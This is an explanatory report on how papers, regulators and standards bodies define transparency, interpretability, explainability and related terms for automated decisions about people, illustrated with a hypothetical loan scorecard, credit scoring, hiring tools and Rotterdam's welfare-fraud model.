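# Explainability, interpretability and related transparency terms for AI decision systems

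## Automated decisions about people and the questions asked of them

Explainability, interpretability and transparency are properties that people want in automated systems that make, or help make, decisions about human beings. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to sift job applications, hospitals to rank patients by urgency, and city governments to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. It is often hard to see how these systems work. Researchers have looked for ways to make them understandable for about half a century, and legislators have more recently begun to require it, but the two groups use the terms in conflicting ways. Transparency is the broadest term. It covers any case in which someone makes information about a system available, whether or not the recipients can understand it. Most of the other terms refer to something more demanding, such as a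 model that a person can follow or a record that an inspector can check.

### From data to a decision

To make an automated decision about a person, someone first collects data about them. A model, meaning a procedure that turns inputs into an output, then computes a score or a category from the data. A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no, and sometimes a member of staff reviews the result before it takes effect. The *decision system* is the model together with all these other parts. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, the *provider* is the one that built or sold it, and the *affected person* is the person the decision is about.

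The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example of the sequence in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What is ADM?* (2026). An insurer uses software to extract words, phrases and sentiment from car drivers' social media posts, and classes each driver as "safe" or "unsafe". It converts the class into a risk score and uses the score to set the premium. The ICO treats the risk score as *profiling* and the setting of the premium as the decision.

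A hypothetical lender judges loan applications with a scorecard, which is a table of points. One applicant has a monthly income of 2,400 euros, has lived at the same address for three years and has missed one payment on an earlier debt.

| Item | Rule | The applicant | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting points | the same for everyone | | 20 |
| Monthly income | 1 point per 100 euros | 2,400 euros | 24 |
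| Time at current address | 2 points per year, 20 at most | 3 years | 6 |
| Missed payments | minus 15 points each | 1 | −15 |
| **Score** | | | **35** |

The lender approves applicants with at least 50 points, so it refuses this applicant, who has 35. The missed payment took off exactly the 15 points the applicant needed. The lender chose the threshold of 50 itself, perhaps because of how much risk it can carry this year, and nothing in the table requires it. With a threshold of 35, the same applicant would get the loan. Explaining the refusal therefore requires knowing the threshold as well as the model.

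Software can make an automated decision however simple it is, so a scorecard that could be added up by hand can count. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) excludes software that merely applies a rule a human has already set, such as a list of the payment cards a business accepts. A scorecard is also a set of rules, but it evaluates a person's circumstances, and the ICO gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with significant effects.

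Real scorecards work on the same principle. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, now scores consumers between 100 and 999 points on twelve criteria, and advertises the result as the world's first completely transparent credit score. A new model can change a score even when nothing about the person changes. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) evaluated cases brought to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026, and found reports that scores had dropped during the changeover to the new score, sometimes markedly, with no recognisable change in the person's behaviour. These cases cannot show how common the drops were, because people whose score rose had little reason to visit an advice centre. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?*, about 25 percent of the companies that used its older industry scores have moved to the new one, and SCHUFA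 expects around 50 percent by the end of 2026. Until the changeover is complete, two companies may see different SCHUFA scores for the same person.

Suppose a competitor of the invented lender uses the same data about the same applicant, but its model consists of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests (is the income above a certain sum? is there a missed payment?), and each path through it ends in a number. A computer derived the tests and numbers from the records of past borrowers. The model combines the numbers from the 500 trees into a score, which falls below the competitor's threshold, so the competitor refuses the loan too. Of the two refusals, only the first is simple enough for a patient child to check.

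From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to flag suspected welfare fraud among about 30,000 recipients. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that the model took in 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and case workers' subjective assessments, and produced a risk score between 0 and 1. According to *Rotterdam risk scores*, an account of the model's code, the model contained 500 decision trees, each with its own numerical output.

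### Where a human may stand

*Interpretable machine learning* (2020), from POST, the UK Parliament's research office, distinguishes decision support, in which a human weighs a system's output together with other information, from automated decision-making, in which the output takes effect with no human involvement. Deployers often believe they are using a system for decision support when it is making automated decisions.

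The best recent evidence comes from hiring. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about tools that score each candidate's suitability. Most of them described the tools as decision support because a hiring manager reviewed the scores and picked the candidates by hand. The report's section *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study in which the tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to look at every application, but reads the green ones carefully, perhaps reads some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, although a human clicked the button. A human did judge the successful candidate, so a single hiring process can involve decision support for some people and automated decisions for others.

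The employers came forward voluntarily, and the ICO writes that "many" of them probably rely on solely automated decisions, but it gives no number. It also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by the background-checking firm Zinc, in which 37 percent reported automating rejections entirely. Each is weak evidence alone, but both suggest that many employers make some hiring decisions by automation alone.

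Under the ICO's draft guidance, human involvement is real only if a person who understands the system's logic and limits, and has the authority to change the outcome, considers the relevant data in every case before the decision takes effect. Spot checks do not qualify, and neither does having helped to design the system. If the invented lender employs a loan officer who opens only the files with 50 points or more, no human is involved in the decision about the applicant with 35. That applicant might still get a human review later. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human *involvement*, which happens while the decision is being made, from human *intervention*, a review that the affected person can ask for after a solely automated decision.

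### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) gives the most widely used explanation of why it is hard to find out how such a system reached its result. It separates three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state hides the workings to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is a lack of technical skill, since reading code and statistical models takes specialist training. The third is a mismatch between how machine-learning models work and how people reason. A model may combine a very large number of inputs (it is "high-dimensional"), and the combinations need not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason.

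Each source needs a different remedy, as the two lenders show. If the first lender keeps its scorecard secret, the applicant cannot know that a missed payment takes off 15 points, and publishing the scorecard would solve that problem completely. If the lender publishes it only as program code, many applicants will not understand it, but a friend who can program could explain it. If the competitor published all 500 trees and hired a teacher, the applicant could follow the path through any one tree, but nobody could keep all 500 in mind at once.

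POST notes that people use the phrase "black box" both for systems too complex to understand and for systems whose owners conceal them. A deployer can easily blame complexity when the real obstacle is concealment.

In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED overcame the secrecy by using freedom of information laws to obtain the code, the training data and the model itself. The journalists also had the skill to run the model. Burrell's third source of opacity, the mismatch, remained because the model passes 315 inputs through 500 trees. Even so, they could find patterns by studying inputs and outputs, and the model appears to discriminate by gender and by language skill, which can stand in for ethnicity. The mismatch therefore makes it very hard to follow how the trees arrive at one person's score, but it is much easier to find out whom the scores disadvantage.

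### Global and local, built in and post hoc

A *global* account of a system covers how it works in general, and a *local* account covers one decision. For the first lender, the table of rules is the global account and the sum 20 + 24 + 6 − 15 = 35 is the local one. A good global account can also help explain a single decision. The address can never bring more than 20 points, so the applicant can work out from the table that even ten years in the same flat would have raised the total to only 49, and the application would still have been refused.

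Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes intrinsic interpretability, which designers achieve by restricting the model's complexity, from post hoc interpretability, which comes from applying another method to the model after training. The scorecard is intrinsically interpretable, but an analyst would need a post hoc method to understand the 500 trees. One such method fits a single small tree that imitates the output of all 500 as closely as it can. Another builds a simple approximation that is accurate only for cases close to this applicant's.

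Mittelstadt points out that researchers often call the approximation itself an "explanation", and finds this confusing. The small tree is a second model that can disagree with the first. It is better to think of it as a tool for deriving statements about the original.

The two distinctions are separate but easy to confuse. The applicant's sum of 35 is local and needs no extra method, while the small tree that imitates the 500 is post hoc and global. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, give "post hoc" as another name for local explainability, understandably, since a person who asks for an explanation after the fact usually has a single decision in mind. Keeping the distinctions separate matters when a deployer promises "an explanation of the decision", because the promise doesn't specify whether the applicant will see the actual calculation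 or another model's approximation of it.

### Five audiences

Different people need different accounts of the same event. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a partly self-driving car that does not slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know at once that the car has not recognised the cyclist. The engineers who later investigate need a detailed record of what every component did, which would have been useless to the driver at the time.

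*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) lists six roles that people can have in relation to a machine learning system, and works through a loan application as one of its scenarios. The six roles become five audiences if the two roles for people who work with the output are merged and the general public replaces the people whose data trained the model.

Developers, whom Tomsett and colleagues call creators, want to know where the model goes wrong and how to improve it. At the hypothetical lender, they might ask whether years at an address predict repayment or whether the rule mostly penalises people who move for work. They need to examine both the model's internal workings and its individual outputs.

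Staff who use the output most need to know whether to rely on it in the case before them. POST describes two mistakes they can make, which are following a system's advice without applying their own knowledge and rejecting the advice of a system that performs well. Tomsett and colleagues divide this group into operators, who enter the data and receive the result, and executors, who make the decision. In a bank, these can be different people, and the employee who talks to the applicant may only be passing on a decision whose logic more senior staff settled long before.

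People affected by a decision ask why it was made. Some are just curious, but Tomsett and colleagues list two practical motives, to challenge the decision and to change it, and these require different information. To challenge a loan refusal, an applicant who has never missed a payment needs to know that the lender's data show a missed one. An applicant who accepts that they missed a payment wants to know what would get them a loan next year. How much people care about an explanation seems to vary with the setting. POST reports that a 36-person citizens' jury convened by the ICO considered explanations more important in recruitment and criminal justice than in health care, where participants valued an accurate result more. The jury was too small to settle the matter, but its preference is easy to understand, since a job applicant's interests may differ from the employer's, while a stroke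 patient and the hospital want the same thing.

Auditors, regulators and courts ask whether the system met a legal or technical standard, in one case or across thousands, often long after the decisions were made. Tomsett and colleagues observe that such an examiner needs the stored decisions and the explanations given at the time, or a way to regenerate those explanations exactly. To test "what if" cases, the examiner also needs the system to respond as it would have on the original date. For the scorecard, keeping a copy of the old table is enough, but meeting this need for a model that keeps updating itself could be very expensive.

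*Interpretable to Whom?* does not give the public a role of its own. The closest role is the data-subject, a person whose records were used to train the model, such as an earlier borrower at a bank. But voters, journalists and people who might someday apply for a loan may also ask whether anyone should use such a system, and who is made worse off by it. The reporters who pursued that question in Rotterdam were neither welfare recipients under investigation nor officials with a right to inspect the system.

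One audience may want information that another would rather withhold. A lender may fear that applicants who know the rules will game them, for instance by overstating how long they have lived at an address. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that the system's owners settle such conflicts in the first instance, by deciding how much each role gets to see.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticizes lists of this kind for confusing what people know with what they need. The lists give developers detailed debugging tools because developers are the experts, but an auditor with much less technical knowledge might want to examine the system just as closely. The paper also finds the roles too static, even when the people who proposed them acknowledge that one person can have several. For example, a loan officer who applies for a mortgage at another bank becomes an affected person but keeps a professional's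 knowledge. The five audiences therefore help predict what people will ask, but are a poor guide to how well any one person will understand the answer.

### From expert systems to the revival of 2016

The demand for explanation predates today's models. Beaudouin and colleagues trace the research back to the 1970s and to expert systems, programs that applied rules and facts written by people. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. But rules accumulated until users could no longer easily understand the whole, even though people had written every one. In 1983 William Clancey drew attention to another gap. MYCIN could cite its rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but the program did not contain the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. In 1991 William Swartout and colleagues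 presented Explainable Expert Systems, a framework they had developed in a programme of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency.

The same problem was harder to solve for neural networks, which learn their internal rules from data. Gerald Peterson wrote in 1993 that they would not be used in critical applications until people were convinced they were reliable, and that this required understanding their inner workings. According to Beaudouin and colleagues, the difficulty of explaining neural networks contributed to the decline of machine learning research during the "AI winters", periods when interest and funding fell sharply.

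They date the revival to 2016 and give three causes. Researchers in deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, needed tools to explain their own results. Industrial firms wanted to put AI into safety-critical products but could not get certification for systems they could not explain. The European Union also adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its law on personal data, which made explanation a question of legal and human rights. Much of the work in the 1990s had served the operational needs of a system's users, such as a radiologist trying to put a program's finding into clinical context. The GDPR directed attention to people who receive a system's result without using it themselves.

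## How papers, standards and laws define the terms

A lender can call its system "transparent" or "explainable" in good faith and still mislead an applicant who defines the term differently. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) compares policy documents from governments and other organisations, and describes the confusion over terms with two words borrowed from Nuñez and Fernandez-Gago. *Synonymy* is the use of several names for one property, as when one author writes "intelligible" where another writes "interpretable". *Homonymy* is the use of one name for several properties. Synonymy only inconveniences readers, but homonymy does more harm because two parties can agree to the same statement and mean different things by it.

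### Transparency

Beaudouin and colleagues start from the dictionary definition of "transparent", which is open to scrutiny and not hidden. This broad sense does not require that anyone can understand the information. Recital 39 in the preamble to the EU's GDPR, which Williams and colleagues quote, goes further by requiring information to be "easily accessible and easy to understand". If the lender with the 500 decision trees posted them all online as program code, it would be transparent in Beaudouin and colleagues' sense but would fall short of the recital, since hardly any applicant could read the code.

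Computer scientists often use "transparent" to describe the model alone. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call a model transparent if its internal logic is fully visible and comprehensible. Mittelstadt uses the word for almost everything about a system except the model, including who designed and tested the system, how they did it, and who governs it. To make the scorecard transparent, a lender who follows Afroogh and colleagues would publish the table of points, while one who follows Mittelstadt would say who set the threshold at 50 and what checks they ran first.

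Policy documents also differ on whether transparency includes access to code. The Montreal Declaration on responsible AI counts access to source code as part of transparency, according to Williams and colleagues. A 2019 OECD report, quoted by Beaudouin and colleagues, describes transparency as mostly about process and says it usually does not include sharing code or datasets. The OECD's AI principles, which governments revised in 2024, are closer to the GDPR. They call for plain information about the factors or logic behind an output, where feasible and useful, so that affected people can understand and challenge the output.

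Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, attribute much of the disagreement about transparency to different views of its purpose. They compared research on explainable AI (XAI) with the draft of the EU's AI Act. Researchers tend to treat transparency as an end in itself, a formal property of a program, while lawmakers treat it as a means to accountability and the protection of rights. Making a model readable can therefore be enough for a researcher, but a lawmaker must also ask whether anyone can use the information, for instance to hold a lender responsible for an error.

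### Interpretability and explainability

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, written for fellow researchers, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued that the field relied too much on "you'll know it when you see it" to judge interpretability. Drawing on Merriam-Webster, they defined interpretability as the ability to explain a system to people or present it to them "in understandable terms". Because this definition already includes explaining, it leaves little separate meaning for explainability. Beaudouin and colleagues looked up "explain" and "interpret" in another dictionary and concluded that explainability and interpretability are synonyms. Tim Miller, whose survey introduced many AI researchers to the psychology of explanation, also equates them.

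"Understandable" needs its own test, and *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) lists two candidates. One, from Miller, is the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. The other, from Been Kim and colleagues, is the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's decisions. A person can pass either test and fail the other. A clerk who has seen a thousand refusals from the 500 trees may predict the next one correctly without knowing how the trees work. An applicant who learns that a missed payment caused the refusal understands the cause, but could not predict the trees' decision on a neighbour's application.

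Authors who distinguish interpretability from explainability do so in different ways. Beaudouin and colleagues report that some practitioners use interpretability for explaining the whole model to an expert and explainability for explaining one decision to an end user. Other authors, including Cynthia Rudin, reserve interpretability for models that people can understand as built and explainability for post hoc accounts of black-box models.

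Afroogh and colleagues take this second usage furthest. They define explainable AI as the use of a second, approximate model, or of estimates of each variable's importance, to explain a black box. They reason that if the second model matched the original completely, the original would no longer be a black box, so an explanation of a black box must be either unfaithful or impossible to confirm as faithful. Whether an explanation is faithful is a question that needs evidence, but they settle it by definition. They also overlook explanations of single decisions. Anyone with access to the 500 trees can rerun them with the missed payment removed and report the new result, which would be exactly true even though the trees remain as hard to follow as before.

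In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) treat interpretability as one part of explainability. Following Leilani Gilpin and colleagues, they require an explanation to have both interpretability, so that people can understand it, and *fidelity*, so that it describes the model correctly. A model that people can understand directly meets both conditions, while an opaque model needs a post hoc explanation that meets them.

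Gyevnar and colleagues would not call every interpretable model explainable. Their example is linear regression, which predicts a value from a weighted sum of inputs. The model is interpretable because a reasonably skilled person can see how the data lead to the result. But the weights would probably mean nothing to a layperson, and the system becomes explainable only when it also produces an account that communicates them.

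Researchers were still redefining interpretability and explainability in 2026. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) ties interpretability to a model's structure and explainability to its scientific content. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with the wrong gravitational constant, because its form would be the same. To explain a model, a scientist must first interpret at least part of it, then connect what it has learned with existing knowledge of the field. In *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), an observer interprets by deriving an understanding from something, and a communicator explains by constructing an account for someone else. For example, an employee who writes a lender's refusal letter explains, and the applicant who reads it interprets. The applicant may not understand the letter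 even if it is well written.

The two lenders show how much depends on the choice of definition. Suppose the competitor's software now prints a short list of reasons with each refusal. It computes these reasons with a simpler model that imitates the 500 trees for similar applicants.

| Definitions from | The scorecard alone | The 500 trees with the printed list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Markus and colleagues | Explainable | Explainable if people can understand the list and it matches the trees |
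| Gyevnar and colleagues | Interpretable, but not explainable until the system also produces an account | Explainable if the list is relevant and accurate, but not interpretable |
| Afroogh and colleagues | Interpretable | A black box with an explanation of doubtful faithfulness |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Interpretable, and explainable if the points fit what is known about borrowers | Interpretable in part, and explainable if the reasons fit what is known about borrowers |

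A bank that advertises for an "explainable credit model" could thus reject the scorecard under one definition and buy it under another.

### How and why

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to distinguish three of the terms by the question each one answers. In its *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), a voluntary risk management framework for organisations that build or use AI, transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability can answer "why" it made the decision and what the result means to the user. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) assigns "how" and "why" the same way, but also reports that Gilpin and colleagues define an explanation as an answer to a "why" question.

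The explanatory report to the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI reverses these definitions. It defines explainability as the capacity to give understandable explanations of why a system produced its output, as far as technically feasible, and interpretability as the ability to understand how it did so. Zhong finds the same usage in a group of papers that treat interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability. In a rival group, every explainable model is interpretable, but not every interpretable model is explainable. A third group uses the words interchangeably.

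The international standards bodies ISO and IEC also connect explainability with "why". In ISO/IEC 22989, a common AI vocabulary for companies, public agencies and the writers of other standards, they define explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand (ISO/IEC, 2022). A note adds that the answer to "why" need not argue that the result was the best one.

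Ordinary questions do not divide so neatly. The lender arrived at 35 points by adding up the points in its table, and it refused the loan because the missed payment left the total below 50. Both answers come from the same table. It is harder to say why a missed payment should lose the applicant 15 points, and neither the arithmetic nor the threshold explains that. A buyer who writes "explainability" into a contract would do better to list the questions the supplier must answer than to cite a definition.

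Official definitions are also changing. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk, NIST (2021) treated transparency as whether the output is sufficient to evaluate compliance. Its 2023 framework defined transparency as the extent to which information is available to the people who interact with a system, whether or not they know they are doing so. NIST is now revising that framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which concerns these three definitions.

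In September 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) issued TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability and interpretability. It covers methods for meeting the explainability objectives of different groups, including academia, industry, policy makers and end users, throughout a system's life cycle. In November, ISO/IEC (2025) published a taxonomy of the information that different groups may need for transparency. Both documents match methods or information to the people who need them, which is probably more useful than another attempt at a universal definition.

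### Interpretability as the study of a network's internals

Researchers who work on large neural networks often use "interpretability" as the name of the field that studies how a network's internal parts produce its output, also called *mechanistic interpretability*. Afroogh and colleagues' glossary defines mechanistic interpretability as identifying how individual components, such as neurons and layers, work together to carry out algorithms and generate predictions. Gambhir and colleagues count it as a major part of what they mean by interpretability.

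This usage almost reverses the older one. Statisticians call a model interpretable when people can already follow it, whereas researchers usually do interpretability work on a neural network because nobody can. The results may also be complex, as Afroogh and colleagues note. A correct map of a thousand interacting components could help a developer find a fault without helping a refused applicant understand the decision. A provider that advertises its "interpretability research" is therefore not claiming that customers or affected people can understand its models.

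### Understanding, fidelity and reasons

*Intelligibility* emphasizes the audience. Williams and colleagues quote the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which used the term in 2018 for "the broader issue" of making AI understandable. The committee used "technical transparency" more narrowly, for access to a system's workings. Williams and colleagues treat intelligibility and interpretability as one concept with a lay and a technical side. On the technical side, a model is easiest to interpret when it has few inputs and each one always pushes the result in the same direction at a constant rate. The scorecard has only three inputs, and each always pushes the same way, but the points for time at an address stop rising after ten years.

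*Simulability*, which is stricter and easier to check, means that a person can work out the model's output for a given input. The term comes from Zachary Lipton, who made it one of three levels of model transparency. Selbst and Barocas, whom Beaudouin and colleagues quote, call simulation a "remarkably flat and functional definition of understanding". A person who can run the scorecard by hand knows what it will do, but may not know why the lender designed it that way. Selbst and Barocas still regard simulability as a minimum for any richer understanding.

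Markus and colleagues divide fidelity into *soundness*, meaning that the explanation is true of the model, and *completeness*, meaning that it contains enough information to compute the output. "We refused you because of a missed payment" is sound for the applicant with 35 points, but incomplete, because nobody could calculate 35 from it. They divide interpretability into *clarity*, which requires similar explanations for similar cases, and *parsimony*, which requires a compact form. Completeness and parsimony can conflict. A printout of all 500 trees would be complete, but too long for the applicant to use.

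Unlike these terms, a *justification* gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. "Stopping was lawful and safe" justifies the action without mentioning the calculations that turned camera images into braking. The lender could likewise explain its arithmetic without having a good reason for the 15-point deduction, or have a good reason that its model applied wrongly. An applicant who wants to overturn the refusal may therefore need both an explanation of the calculation and a justification for it.

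### Traceability and auditability

Traceability comes from logistics, where companies follow goods through each stage of production. In its 2019 ethics guidelines for the European Commission, the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI applied the term to a system's data, development and deployment, and expected documented records of each. Williams and colleagues report that Joshua Kroll defines it as whether people can understand a system's outputs through the process by which others designed and developed it. Beaudouin and colleagues focus on the individual decision and the factors that contributed to it. These definitions require different records. Notes from the meeting that chose the threshold would satisfy Kroll's definition, but an applicant's lawyer would also want the log entry from the day of the refusal that shows one missed payment.

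An *auditable* system is one that an examiner can assess. Beaudouin and colleagues make traceability a condition of auditability, because auditors must locate information before they can evaluate it. Traceability also matters for explanations because, as Mittelstadt adds, nobody can compute an explanation after the event without the right data.

Williams and colleagues sort the terms by whether an operator supplies information unasked ("push") or someone else demands it ("pull"). They class transparency and interpretability as mainly push, explainability as both, and auditability, which they link to the newer term *reviewability*, as pull. Supplying more explanations cannot replace auditability, because a lender that writes an explanation also chooses what to leave out. When an auditor can ask for the records, the auditor makes that choice instead.

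### Two roots of testability

Engineers and courts developed the concept of testability separately. In software engineering, the standard ISO/IEC 25010 defines it as how effectively people can set test criteria for a product and test whether the product meets them. In American law, the concept comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 case about expert evidence that a drug had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to consider, among other things, whether anyone can test an expert's theory or technique, and whether anyone has.

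An engineer testing the scorecard checks that it turns the applicant's data into 35 points and that the system refuses anyone below 50. A judge thinking along the lines of *Daubert* would ask whether people with a missed payment repay less often, which the lender could check against its past loans. The scorecard could calculate every score correctly even if this assumption about borrowers were false.

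Neither question requires anyone to understand the model's internals. Engineers distinguish black-box testing, which considers only inputs and outputs, from white-box testing, which uses the internal structure to design test cases. But Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that for complex tasks nobody can list every situation in which a system might fail, so complete testing is almost never possible. They recommend interpretability as a way to check whether the system's reasoning is sound in situations the tests do not cover. People who trust tests more than explanations have to argue either that tests miss little or that explanations do not make up for what tests miss.

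### Which term contains which

Beaudouin and colleagues treat explainability and interpretability as parts of transparency. Transparency contributes to traceability, to auditability and finally to *accountability*, which means that someone must answer for what the system does. They report that Waltl and Vogl instead make transparency and interpretability subcategories of explainability, and that the European Commission puts explainability, traceability and communication with those concerned under transparency.

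The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute defined "explanation" most broadly, in their 2020 guidance on AI decisions. Of their six types, only the rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision. The others cover who is responsible, what data went into the decision, and what the organisation has done about fairness, safety and performance, and the decision's impact. Much of this is what Mittelstadt calls transparency. The High-Level Expert Group uses *explicability* for an ethical principle. Under the group's guidelines, measures such as traceability and auditability may have to substitute for an explanation when nobody can explain why a model produced an output, so a system can satisfy explicability without being explainable.

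Beaudouin and colleagues consider these differences important only as evidence that there is no consensus. That seems right for researchers, who can define their terms at the start of a paper, but less convincing for anyone with a duty to comply. The Commission's definition of transparency includes explainability, so a lender that promises transparency in that sense promises both. In Waltl and Vogl's scheme, the same promise covers only one part of an explanation.

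### Are the words too relative to use?

Some critics conclude that definitions cannot solve the problem. Lipton argued in 2016 that interpretability is not one concept, because people want it for different reasons and propose unrelated properties to achieve it. Maya Krishnan doubts that the concept is clear enough to do what people expect of it, and argues that other methods can often achieve the same goals. Yishan Zhou and David Danks add that engineers, users and affected people need different kinds of intelligibility, so a system can be intelligible to one group but not to another.

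Afroogh and colleagues write that a model's opacity depends on who is looking at it. A model can be a black box to AI developers because they cannot follow its computations, to scientists because they cannot connect it with their field, or to lay users because they cannot make everyday sense of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect a person's experience with a task to affect how they group information, and therefore what they can take in.

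Definitions often include the audience. In a widely cited 2020 survey, Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define an explainable AI as one that makes its functioning clear or easy to understand for a given audience. "This model is interpretable" is incomplete without a specified audience, just as "this is the right dose" is incomplete without a specified patient. Both terms are still meaningful, even though they apply differently to different people.

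With an audience and a purpose in place, the claim becomes something researchers can test. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three ways to do it:

- They can have real users do the real task. Their example is how well a decision tree with fewer than four levels helps doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30.
- They can give people a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation and an input.
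- They can leave people out and measure a stand-in, such as the number of inputs. This works best once earlier experiments with people have shown that the stand-in means something, though it may also suit a method that is still immature or a case where experiments on people would be unethical.

For the scorecard, a lender could make the specific, though possibly false, claim that nine out of ten applicants can calculate their own score within five minutes.

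The reply answers the charge that the words are meaningless, but it does not settle who chooses the audience and the purpose. If the lender chooses, it can pick its own statisticians, show that they understand the 500 trees well enough to maintain them, and call the system interpretable. Success at one purpose also does not guarantee success at another, since an applicant who can predict a refusal may still be unable to show that it was a mistake. Krishnan's doubt about whether interpretability is needed also remains, because a well-defined property can still be the wrong one to ask for.

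### Working senses

From here on, this report uses *interpretability* for the model and *explainability* for accounts of its outputs, whether they cover "how" or "why". The table also includes *contestability* and *recourse*, two terms for what an affected person can do after a refusal.

| Term | Working sense | What it is a property of | Main audience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | Someone makes information about the system available, whether or not the recipients can understand it | The decision system and the organisations behind it | Anyone with access |
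| Interpretability | A person can understand the model from its own structure | The model | Developers, expert users, examiners |
| Explainability | Someone can give an understandable account of how or why an output arose | The decision system, including any explanation method | Staff who use the output, affected people |
| Intelligibility | A stated audience does in fact understand the model or the account | The model or account, together with its audience | Whichever audience the claim names |
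| Simulability | A person can work out the output for a given input | The model | Developers, examiners, sometimes affected people |
| Fidelity | An explanation matches what the model really does | The explanation | Everyone who relies on it |
| Justification | Reasons show that a decision is right under the applicable rules | The decision | Affected people, courts |
| Traceability | Records let someone follow a decision back to its data, model version and human steps | The records | Auditors, investigators |
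| Auditability | An independent examiner can obtain what an assessment against a stated standard requires | The decision system and its records | Auditors, regulators, courts |
| Testability | People can set criteria for the system's behaviour and run tests to see whether it meets them | The system's behaviour | Developers, auditors, regulators |
| Contestability | A person can challenge a decision as wrong and have it corrected | The decision procedure | Affected people |
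| Recourse | A person can change something about their situation so that a later decision goes the other way | The person's options under the decision rule | Affected people |

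## The view that people must be able to understand the model itself

Some researchers hold that anyone making serious decisions about people should use a model that people can read, rather than an opaque model with an explanation attached. The best-known statement of this view is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). A post hoc explanation is usually a second model that can disagree with the first, so anyone who relies on it must check two models for faults. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision "unless absolutely necessary", and it may never be necessary. The rule doesn't cover handwriting recognition or online advertising, where a single error does little harm. In the example of the two hypothetical lenders, the competitor would have to show that no readable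 model predicts repayment as well as its 500 trees.

### Three levels of readability

What counts as readable depends on how much of the model a person has to grasp. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three levels:

- *Simulability* concerns the whole model. A person can take the inputs and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability* concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
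- *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. People understand how it arrives at a model and can, for example, prove that it will settle on a single solution.

The scorecard is simulable, since the applicant only has to add four numbers. It is also decomposable, because every line has a plain meaning. The third level depends on where the points came from, which the table doesn't show. If an analyst fitted a linear model to past loans, mathematicians can prove that training leads to one solution. If a committee picked the points in a meeting, there is no learning algorithm to understand.

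The 500 trees are harder to understand. An applicant follows only one path through each tree, but if each path has five tests, scoring one application takes 2,500 tests and a sum of 500 numbers. A person could do this by hand in a day and still not understand the model as a whole. Lipton notes that a tree can be very large even when each path through it is short, so simulability may come in two kinds, one based on the size of the model and one on the work needed for a single prediction. Anyone can understand a part such as the test "is the income above 2,000 euros?", but the number at the end of one tree means little without the other 499.

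The trees come closest to passing at the third level. Programs that grow trees follow published procedures, but many choose one test at a time and do not guarantee the best possible trees. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) instead defines this level as understanding the procedure the model uses to generate its output, and requires only that a user can inspect the model mathematically. The trees arguably pass by that definition, since the model just follows one path through each tree and combines the numbers.

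The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the levels as nested, so a simulable model also has the other two properties. That is plausible if the third level concerns how a model generates its output, but not if it concerns training, as it does for Lipton. For example, the applicant could add up the scorecard's points even if an opaque program had chosen them.

### When a simple formula is too long to follow

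A linear model is a weighted sum of its inputs:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

A person can easily calculate a score by hand from three inputs. With 4,000 inputs, someone who needs ten seconds for each multiplication and addition would take about eleven hours to score one applicant. At the same speed, a plain weighted sum of the 315 inputs that Rotterdam used would have taken nearly an hour per welfare recipient. The person would also learn little from the 4,000-input calculation, because it would produce thousands of small contributions, and Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once.

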